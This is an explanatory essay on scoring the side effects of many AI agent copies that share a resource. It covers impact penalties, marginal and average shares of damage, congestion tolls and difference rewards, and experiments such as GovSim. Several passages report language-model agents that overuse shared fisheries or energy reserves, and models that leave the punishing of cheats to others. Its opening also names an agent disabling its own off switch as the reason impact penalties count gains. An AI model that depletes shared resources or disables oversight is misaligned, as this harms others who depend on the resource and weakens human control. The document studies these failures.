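Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. After doing nothing, the agent could earn 10 on the first and 6 on the second. After acting, it could earn 7 and 8. The penalty adds the sizes of the two changes, 3 + 2 = 5. Turner and colleagues divide this by the total attainable after doing nothing, here 16, and multiply by a weight λ, normally 0.67, which reduces the agent's reward by about 0.21. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and the designers want to discourage that.

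The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. In the grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough for the agent to avoid side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extended the method to other kinds of score and proposed adjusting λ while the agent runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Why every copy can score zero

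For one of the 30,000 instances using the archive, the stepwise inaction baseline is a world in which it doesn't send its request and its copies still send theirs. Turner and colleagues chose a baseline that allows for the responses of other agents in the environment, such as people. For any one instance, the other 29,999 are part of that environment. The archive fails whether or not this instance sends its request, so the failure adds nothing to its penalty, or to any other instance's. Raising β or λ can't help, because the penalty they would multiply is zero.

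So a standard impact penalty scores each instance by its marginal effect. This parallel with carbon accounting is an inference, as are the conclusions about the archive below. Neither Krakovna's team nor Turner's makes the comparison, and their experiments don't include many copies of one agent.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the same weakness for a single agent. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a deviation when the baseline is a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task. In the archive case, the other copies' requests play the same role as the crash, because they would happen whatever one copy did.

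The penalty also changes abruptly near the limit. If the archive receives exactly 20,001 requests, it is like Steen's container with eleven people, and the penalty charges every instance the full 60,000 units, or 1.2 billion in total. One more request reduces every charge to zero, although the archive is now slightly more overloaded.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) listed groups of agents as an open problem for this research. It also raised the possibility that one agent may be able to undo another's side effects, which the archive example leaves out. If some instances could easily repair the index, a penalty that ignored this would overstate the damage.

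### What each score recommends

Suppose a request is worth 1 unit to whoever asked for it. An instance that counts its marginal effect compares this benefit of 1 with damage of 0 and proceeds. All 30,000 instances do the same, so the net result is 30,000 − 60,000 = −30,000. An instance that counts its average share compares the benefit of 1 with damage of 2 and holds back, which leaves the archive undamaged but every request unanswered. A cap of 20,000 requests gives a better result than either method. The table shows the net result for this and two other values of a request.

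| Value of a request | Marginal score | Average score | Cap of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All proceed: −30,000 | None proceed: 0 | 20,000 |
| 3 | All proceed: 30,000 | All proceed: 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 7 | All proceed: 150,000 | All proceed: 150,000 | 140,000 |

If each request is worth 3, every request passes under the average score, even though the cap would double the net result. The average share of 2 is too low because it spreads the damage over all 30,000 requests, when withdrawing 10,000 of them would prevent it. The incremental saving from withdrawing those 10,000 is 60,000, or 6 per request withdrawn, so the cap is worthwhile as long as a request is worth less than 6.

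This only works for the right number of withdrawals.

| Requests withdrawn | Damage avoided | Saving per request withdrawn | Net result at a value of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −30,001 |
| 9,999 | 0 | 0 | −39,999 |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 6 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 60,000 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | 2 | 0 |

If 9,999 instances hold back, the result is worse than if none do, because they give up their answers and the archive fails anyway. Heijungs accepted that larger changes in pollution need incremental factors, and the archive is an extreme case. Calculating the right factor requires knowing the archive's limit and how many requests are coming. The archive's owner might know both, but a single instance probably doesn't.

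### A queue instead of a breakdown

Many shared systems slow down gradually instead of failing at a limit. Suppose the 30,000 requests join a queue in which each one makes all the others wait slightly longer, so that the total delay grows with the square of the number of requests. If the delay costs

requests² ÷ 15,000

units, then 30,000 requests cost 60,000 units. The total and the average share are the same as for the archive. But if one instance withdraws, the cost falls by almost exactly 4 units, twice its average share, because the others also wait less.

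So a request worth 3 now passes on the average score but fails on the marginal score, the reverse of the earlier disagreement. If all 30,000 instances proceed, the net result is 30,000. If instances drop out one at a time for as long as the marginal effect is more than 3, they stop when 22,500 requests are left, and the net result is 33,750, the highest possible.

If each request is worth 1 and instances drop out one at a time, they end up making 7,500 requests, for a net value of 3,750. If they used the average share instead, they would stop at 15,000 requests, where the harm from the delay equals the value of the answers.

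"One at a time" matters because if all 30,000 instances compare the figure of 4 with 3 at the same moment, they all withdraw and the net result is zero. The marginal effect correctly measures any one of those withdrawals, but not all of them together.

### Do copies of a model choose alike?

People rarely all withdraw at the same moment, but copies of one model might. In a 2024 statement that Willison (2024) quotes, Jason Clinton of Anthropic explained that every server running a given Claude model loads the same unchanging file and runs the same software. Copies can still behave differently, since each has different text in front of it and the software usually adds some randomness to the choice of words. But if 30,000 copies have similar instructions and face the same archive, their choices will probably be much more alike than those of 30,000 people. (How much more alike would have to be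 measured.)

This weakens Isaacs, Lerner and Russell's argument about buying chickens, which depends on a wide spread of possible totals. If the number of other requests is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40,000, an instance has a 1 in 40,001 chance of being the one that breaks the archive, and the expected damage is about 1.5 units, which is enough to rule out a request worth 1.

If copies choose alike, there may be only two likely totals, with nearly all the others either sending their requests or holding back. The number of others sending requests is then almost never exactly 20,000, so the expected marginal effect again falls to about zero, even though the instance doesn't know which total will occur.

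An instance might reason that if it uses less of the resource, its copies probably will too. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should take credit for choices that match its own but that it doesn't cause. A developer doesn't have to settle this, because changing the model causes every copy to change.

Anthropic asks its Claude models to think partly in these terms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values the company tries to train into them, says that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different intentions send it messages. It suggests imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, and asking what the best response to all of them would be. It also says that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one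 user in a million could use the help to hurt others.

For many requests, thinking about the policy gives the same answer as thinking about one message. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 999 would gain 1 unit each from an answer and one would do 500 units of harm. Answering all of them has a net benefit of 499 units, and answering one at random has an expected benefit of about 0.5. In such cases, thinking about the policy is a useful way to estimate the odds. It gives a different answer only when the effects of separate responses combine, as they do at the archive.

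Askell and colleagues discuss some effects that do combine. They warn that errors can "be duplicated across conversations", and note that thinking in terms of policies can help when users split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. They also ask Claude to see itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that anyone seizing power illegitimately has always needed. Refusals work as a check only when enough people refuse. One soldier who refuses to fire on protesters rarely stops a coup, so a marginal score would usually excuse him for firing.

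But their list of things to weigh when a request might cause harm also includes a marginal consideration, the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions, which matters if, for example, the information is freely available. They still want Claude to be hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could find them elsewhere. So they use both kinds of reasoning and leave the balance to judgement. None of these passages is about overloading a shared resource, so applying them to the archive is another inference.

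### Instance, policy or deployment?

The three figures for the archive apply to different decisions. A single instance can only decide whether to send its own request, and its copies carry on either way, so the marginal effect of zero is accurate, but only for that one decision.

A developer chooses a policy, meaning what every copy does in a given situation. If the only policies are "always send" and "never send", then at a value of 1 "never send" is better, with a net result of zero instead of −30,000. But a policy can also have each copy send its request with a probability of 65.5%, which doesn't require the copies to communicate. The archive will then receive about 19,650 requests. Random variation will push the number above 20,000 only about once in 100,000 days, so the net result is usually within 400 units of the best possible.

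This policy needs an independent random draw for each copy and a good estimate of the fleet's size. With 31,000 copies, the same policy would produce about 20,300 requests, and the archive would almost certainly fail.

An operator, the company that builds a service on the model, makes the larger decision about deployment: how many instances to run, and whether to spread them over the day or pay for more capacity. Krakovna and colleagues mention a suitable baseline from Armstrong and Levinstein, in which nobody ever turns the AI system on. For the archive, using this baseline means comparing the whole fleet's benefits with the full 60,000 units of damage. At a value of 1, the operator learns that the deployment does more harm than good. To find out that 20,000 instances would have been fine, it has to compare fleets of different sizes.

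*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) scores a designer's change to the surroundings by adding up the side effects it prevents for all the agents and subtracting the cost of the change. Its example is a road with potholes that many self-driving cars use. Suppose that filling the holes costs 1,000 units and saves each car 2, while a lower speed limit costs 50 and saves each car 1.5. Scoring each car separately would justify neither change, because each costs more than it saves any one car. With 100 cars, the speed limit gains 100 units and filling the holes loses 800. With 10,000 cars, filling the holes gains 19,000 and the speed limit gains 14,950.

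That formula adds up a separate side effect for each car, so it doesn't work for the archive, where all the requests together cause the damage. But we can make the same comparison using the total. Suppose a second server costs 15,000 units and lets the archive handle every request. If each request is worth 1 unit, the net result is 15,000, which is worse than the cap, but if each is worth 3, it is 75,000, which is better.

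Scoring operators instead of instances doesn't always solve the problem. If three operators run 10,000 instances each, any one of them could save the archive by withdrawing, so each has an effect of 60,000. If four operators run 7,500 each, the archive still gets 22,500 requests when one of them withdraws, so each operator's effect is zero. According to Askell and colleagues, Anthropic requires operators to take responsibility for the appropriate use of Claude on their platforms, but each of these four could truthfully report that its platform made no difference. Someone who can see all four, such as the archive's owner or the model's developer, would have to act.

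### Can an instance answer for its fleet?

A developer could instead score every instance on the fleet's full 60,000 units. The obvious objection is that this blames an instance for something it can't control. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* points out that instances don't share memory, and that many exist only briefly to do a subtask without knowing how it fits into the larger task. Such an instance can't know that 29,999 others are about to use the same archive.

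The fleet score might not change the instance's choice either. If the instance loses 60,000 whether or not it sends its request, sending it is still 1 unit better. If it loses 60,000 only when it sends the request, it will never use the archive, even on a day when nobody else does. The fleet score makes more sense for choosing between versions of a model before release, since a new version changes what all the copies do and nobody has to blame any particular instance.

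A fleet score can also hide a single faulty instance. Suppose 19,000 instances send one request each, and another gets stuck in a loop and sends 11,000. The archive again receives 30,000 requests and fails.

| Score | Looping instance | Each other instance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal effect | 60,000 | 0 |
| Average share, by request | 22,000 | 2 |
| Fleet's effect | 60,000 | 60,000 |

Here the marginal score is clearly the best of the three because it charges only the instance whose behaviour changed the result. A difference reward, which equals the group's result minus what the result would have been without the agent's action, uses the same comparison.

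*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with agents whose actions cause side effects only in combination. Each agent plans with a model that covers its own task but not the joint effects. A separate program, the metareasoner, has access to the penalty for those effects, monitors the agents and assigns blame. This answers the objection that agents don't know what the others are doing, because they no longer have to work it out. But the metareasoner still needs a rule for dividing a joint penalty. If 30,000 identical instances each send one identical request, there is no obvious reason to blame any of them more than the others. Dividing the penalty equally gives each instance the average share of 2 again, so none sends a request when a request is worth 1.

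The average share also has the weakness of shrinking when more instances split the same work. Suppose a task is worth 12 units and does 20 units of damage. One instance doing the whole task compares 12 with 20 and declines. If ten instances each do a tenth of the task, and the developer rewards every one of them with the full 12 when the task succeeds, each compares 12 with a share of 2 and goes ahead. The task then causes a net loss of 8. If the developer divided the reward as well as the damage, each would compare 1.2 with 2 and decline.

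The marginal score has this problem too, and it is worse. If the operator splits the looping instance's 11,000 requests among 11,000 instances, the fleet again has 30,000 instances with one request each, and the charge falls from 60,000 to zero.

One possible remedy from life-cycle assessment is to fix the functional unit before dividing anything. If the unit is the completed task, the score doesn't depend on how many instances worked on it. Often one instance manages the others. Askell and colleagues describe a Claude instance that directs subagents as the operator or user of each, so the developer could score that instance for the whole task. This fails if a user splits the task across unrelated conversations. Askell and colleagues note that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that a single conversation may not reveal, so the company is better placed than any instance to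 notice the split.

The archive's owner could avoid scoring the instances by refusing every request after the 20,000th, but this limit ignores how much each request is worth. Suppose 10,000 of the 30,000 requests are worth 5 units each and the rest are worth 1. If they arrive in random order, the limit produces about 46,700 units of benefit. If each instance instead counts an average share of 2, only the valuable requests go ahead, the archive survives and the benefit is 50,000. The best result is 60,000, which comes from serving all the valuable requests and half of the others. To achieve it, the owner needs both a limit and a way to put the valuable requests first.

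## How do agents behave under each kind of score?

People and AI agents act on the scores they get, so an accurate score can still lead a group to a bad result. In road traffic, for example, drivers who each choose the fastest route can slow one another down. According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), the economist Arthur Pigou was probably the first to notice this, in 1920.

Suppose two roads connect the same two towns. The wide road takes an hour however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so drivers who care only about their own travel time all choose it, and every journey takes an hour. If half of them took the wide road instead, the other half would arrive in 30 minutes, and the average journey would take 45 minutes.

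These drivers are acting on an average share. The total delay on the narrow road is x × x, so each driver's share is x, the time they spend driving. But the marginal effect of one more driver is 2x, twice the average share, as it was for the queue of requests in the previous section.

The remedy is a toll equal to the delay that one more driver imposes on everyone else:

toll = traffic on the road × extra delay per unit of extra traffic.

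At the best split this is ½ × 1, or the money value of half an hour. Time and toll on the narrow road now add up to x + ½, which equals the wide road's one hour when x is ½, so drivers who still think only of themselves split evenly. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) describes it as well known that such tolls produce the best traffic flow. The tolls alone don't make drivers better off, though, because each driver still gives up the equivalent of an hour, in time or in time plus toll, and the whole saving goes to whoever collects the money.

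The toll also depends on how many people want to travel. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) describes a planner who expects only a quarter of the drivers and therefore sets the toll at ¼. If all the drivers turn up, three-quarters take the narrow road and the average journey takes about 49 minutes. That is longer than 45 minutes, but the toll still achieves most of the saving.

### Why the delays must rise smoothly

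The toll formula uses the slope of the delay, so *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) states it only for differentiable delays, which have no jumps or kinks. Suppose instead that the narrow road takes half an hour for up to half of the drivers, and a full hour once more than half use it. The best split is the same as before. But when everyone is on the narrow road, adding or removing one driver doesn't change the delay, so the slope and the toll are both zero.

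A small toll would work here. Drivers would leave the narrow road until only half remained, and those who stayed would each save 30 minutes. But nobody could find this toll by measuring one driver's effect.

Each added driver should also increase the total delay by at least as much as the previous one did. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) lists this among the conditions under which researchers have proved limits on the harm from selfish routing. Without this condition, drivers who change roads one at a time can get stuck at a bad split of traffic even though a better one exists.

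How much time selfish driving adds depends on how steeply delays rise with traffic. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, it would have almost no delay until it was nearly full, and the best split would bring the average down to 17 minutes. Selfish drivers would still take an hour, three and a half times as long. The ratio of selfish to best average travel time seems to be much smaller in real cities. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate for Singapore that puts it below about 1.1 to 1.2.

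### Rewarding an agent for the difference it makes

Tolls work on people who value money. A designer of AI agents can write the same correction directly into the reward. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer worked on this at NASA in the late 1990s, and their approach led to the difference reward, mentioned in the previous section:

difference reward = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions except this agent's).

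G is the group's result. In some versions, the second term replaces the agent's action with a fixed default instead of removing it.

The second term doesn't contain the agent's own action, so the agent can't change it while the others act the same way. Suppose the group would get 38 without the agent, 40 with the agent's present action, and 43 with a different one. Switching to the different action raises the difference reward from 2 to 5, the same increase as in the group's result. An agent that raises its own reward therefore raises the group's result too.

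Giving every agent the whole group's result also has this property, but it makes learning slow. Suppose 100 agents each add 0 or 1 to the total at random. One agent's choice changes the total by 1, while the choices of the other 99 typically move it up or down by about 5. The agent would have to try each action about 200 times before the effect was twice its standard error. The difference reward subtracts what the others did, so one try of each action is enough.

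A purely individual reward is also easy to learn from, but it can lead agents to choices that lower the total, as it does on Pigou's roads. A crowded bar is a clearer example. Challet and Marsili, in *Shedding light on El Farol*, describe the standard version, in which 100 customers decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. Suppose that with n guests, each guest's evening is worth 1 − n/120, and staying at home is worth 0. An agent rewarded only for its own evening always goes, because the evening is worth 1/6 even with 100 guests. All 100 therefore go, and the total is about 17. Under the difference reward, an agent gains by going only if its presence raises the total. The 60th guest raises it slightly and the 61st lowers it slightly, so 60 go and the total is 30, the highest possible.

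Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, report that a system they designed this way performed nearly optimally on a bar problem. How impressive this is depends on the version of the problem. In the original, a crowded bar is worse than staying home, so customers have a selfish reason to keep away. Challet and Marsili show that average attendance then settles near 60 even if the customers are automata with no intelligence.

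*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* points out that the customers can't all predict the attendance correctly. If everyone expects a crowd, nobody goes, and the prediction is wrong. The difference reward doesn't remove this problem, because it holds the other customers' actions fixed when they may all be changing at once.

### Aircraft and StarCraft

Tumer and Agogino (2007) ran a more realistic test in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, which aimed to reduce delays that, by official US estimates, had exceeded 322,000 hours in 2005. Their agents are fixes, which are points in the sky that aircraft fly through, so the number of agents doesn't grow with the number of aircraft. Each agent sets how far apart aircraft must be when they pass its fix. A larger gap relieves congestion further along but adds delay, and the group's result counts both.

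In tests on FACET, a NASA air traffic simulator, Agogino and Tumer (2007) found that agents with personalized rewards reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with agents that were all rewarded for the group's result. The reduction was up to 67% compared with an industry method based on random sampling. In *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, they also let the agents hold aircraft on the ground and reroute them, and the advantage over the shared reward grew to as much as 80%.

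Those "up to" figures are best cases. Agogino and Tumer's *Evolving Distributed Agents for Managing Air Traffic* reports gains without that qualifier, from a related experiment with 300 aircraft and two points of congestion that used artificial evolution to train the agents. Judging each agent by the whole system's result improved on a direct evolutionary search by 40%, and judging it by the difference it made to that result added another 30%.

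Calculating the second term of a difference reward can take a lot of computation, since in principle it requires rerunning the simulation without each agent. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) estimates the term instead. During training, a central program (the critic) learns to predict the team's result from everyone's actions. It then compares the predicted result of an agent's action with the average predicted result over all the actions the agent might have taken, weighted by how likely each was, while keeping the teammates' actions fixed.

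Suppose a soldier in a video game attacks 75% of the time and retreats otherwise, and the critic predicts a team result of 10 if it attacks and 4 if it retreats. The weighted average is 8.5, so attacking scores +1.5 and retreating −4.5. This method, COMA, was tested on battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with each agent controlling one unit. It learned faster and played better in the end than other methods of the same family, and came close to the best systems in which one controller directs every unit. The paper leaves large numbers of agents to future work, because a central critic is harder to train when there are many agents.

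### When no single agent can change the result

Difference rewards work poorly when a result depends on enough agents acting together. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game of this kind, though it doesn't train agents with difference rewards. Each agent has 1 unit, which it can keep or contribute. If at least half of the agents contribute, they avert a disaster and every agent receives 2 units.

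Suppose agents did learn this game from difference rewards. One agent's contribution matters to the others only if it is the one that reaches the threshold. The table shows how often that happens when the others contribute at random, and how much a contribution changes the group's total on average.

| Agents | Chance that each other agent contributes | Chance that one contribution decides the result | Average change in the group's total |
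|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 37.5% | +2 |
| 256 | 50% | 5% | +25 |
| 256 | 40% | 0.03% | −0.8 |

In the last row, an agent loses its unit every time it contributes and almost never sees any benefit, so it learns to keep the unit. The others learn the same, which makes the threshold even harder to reach, until no one contributes and the total is 256. If exactly half contributed, the total would be 640. No agent can improve on 256 by changing only its own action, so the difference reward contains no information about the better outcome. The marginal penalty for overloading the archive fails for the same reason.

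Curran, Agogino and Tumer, in *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem*, also say that earlier successes with difference rewards came from problems with soft constraints, where each further breach of a limit adds a little to the penalty. To handle hard limits, they combined difference rewards with a method that divides the problem into parts.

### Language models share a lake

Agents built on large language models usually have habits from their training, and nobody recalculates their reward after each action. Whether they look after a shared resource depends largely on how they reason about it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of this.

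Five copies of one model play fishermen who share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch. They then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts 12 months. Two other versions use the same mathematics but replace the lake with a pasture or with a river that factories pollute.

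Together, the five agents can take 50 tons a month forever, which is 10 tons each. If each takes 20 tons, they empty the lake in the first month and catch nothing afterward, whereas taking 10 a month gives each agent 120 tons over the year. Even a selfish agent should therefore want the fishery to last. The damage from overfishing is also easy to trace to one agent. If the other four take 40 tons between them, an agent that catches 11 tons instead of 10 leaves 98 tons for the next month instead of 100.

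Most models failed anyway. Each model played 15 runs, five in each version, and the table gives the share that lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Runs that survived |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% |
| Smaller models | 0% |

When Piatti and colleagues stopped the four strongest models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. The survival rate of GPT-4o groups fell from 53.3% to 33.3% when a single agent that pursued only its own profit joined after three months.

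Piatti and colleagues suspected that the models weren't working out what would happen if they were all greedy. So they borrowed an idea from moral philosophy called universalization, which means asking "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, groups survived four months longer, and each agent collected 29 more units.

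This doesn't quite isolate the effect of the question, because the sentence also states the sustainable amount, which would also help a model that understood the danger but got the arithmetic wrong. Arithmetic does seem to be part of the problem, since models that calculated the limit better in separate tests also kept the resource going for longer.

### Does the result hold for newer models?

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery version with most of the original models and some newer ones. The results agree with the original, but there were only three runs for each setup.

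| Model | Months survived | With the universalization sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

The sentence helped even where survival couldn't improve. GPT-4o had been too cautious, catching 71 of the 120 tons available to each agent over the year, and the sentence raised the catch to 116.

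Curvo and colleagues also reversed the scenario, so that housemates had to remove rubbish before it made their home unlivable. The mathematics stayed the same, but nearly all the models lasted the full year, including several that had emptied the lake within two months. A model's result in the fishery is therefore weak evidence about how it would treat a shared server.

Newer models still fail in some settings. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim with five copies of a Qwen3.5 model that couldn't talk to each other and didn't get the universalization sentence. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the groups lasted about three of the 12 months on average. Asking each agent to predict what the others would do raised this only to about four. An agent that expects its copies to harvest has a reason to harvest first, and all of them reach that conclusion at the same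 time.

Yuan and colleagues got much better results by having each agent work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, then take the part matching its label, A0 to A4. These groups lasted about ten months, and nearly the full 12 months in the fishery. In effect, each agent used an average share of what the resource could sustain, instead of an average share of the damage. When the researchers removed the step in which agents judged whether they were competing for the same resource, the agents divided the full stock, and survival fell to about seven months.

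In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 in charge of homes that shared an energy reserve. The agents couldn't communicate and were told to keep their own power on. All three models preserved the reserve as long as the homes needed no more than it could replace. When the homes needed 20% more, early requests averaged 1.21 times the replacement rate, and within five to seven rounds the reserve fell below the level at which it refills fastest.

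Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested agents would sustain the reserve if they gave reasonable weight to their own future supply. The models behaved more like impatient agents, harming themselves as well as their copies.

Letting agents make their own rules helps in easier conditions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could fine one another, move resources between members or expel somebody. This raised the rate of whole-group survival by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but made no difference when there weren't enough fish for all five. Better reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models built for reasoning left the burden of punishing cheats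 to others more often than ordinary models did, and their groups earned less.

The 2025 replication supports the universalization result for models of that generation. The failures that the universalization sentence was meant to fix have persisted into 2026, but it is less clear whether the sentence would fix them in the newest models, because the experiments with Qwen3.5 and the energy reserve didn't try it.

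### When everyone should not do the same

Universalization suits GovSim because the best plan is for all five agents to do the same thing. It doesn't help on Pigou's roads, where the average journey takes an hour whether everyone takes the narrow road or everyone takes the wide one. Universalization becomes useful there only if an agent can imagine everyone following a mixed policy, such as tossing a coin to choose a road, which gives an average of about 45 minutes.

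In the disaster game with 256 agents, universalization avoids the worst mistakes but not all of the waste. "Everyone contributes" gives a total of 512, twice as much as "nobody contributes", but 128 of the contributions are unnecessary. Willis and colleagues saw similar waste with real models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for an agent that cared either about the group or about itself, and then had the models turn those strategies into programs. In the disaster game, groups did best when only about half of the programs were group-minded, because with more than that, too many agents contributed.

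Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could see how well other users' agents were doing and tended to copy the more successful ones. The table shows the groups' totals on a scale from 0% (the worst) to 100% (the best possible).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

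In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents. In a small group, an agent that holds back noticeably improves the result for everyone, including its own user, and a few groups consist entirely of such agents and do very well. In a large group, the benefit of its restraint is spread over 63 others, while a selfish agent earns more and others imitate it. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the trouble of switching, so Willis and colleagues present it as a warning that competition pushes users toward selfish agents, and they don't predict how fast that would happen.
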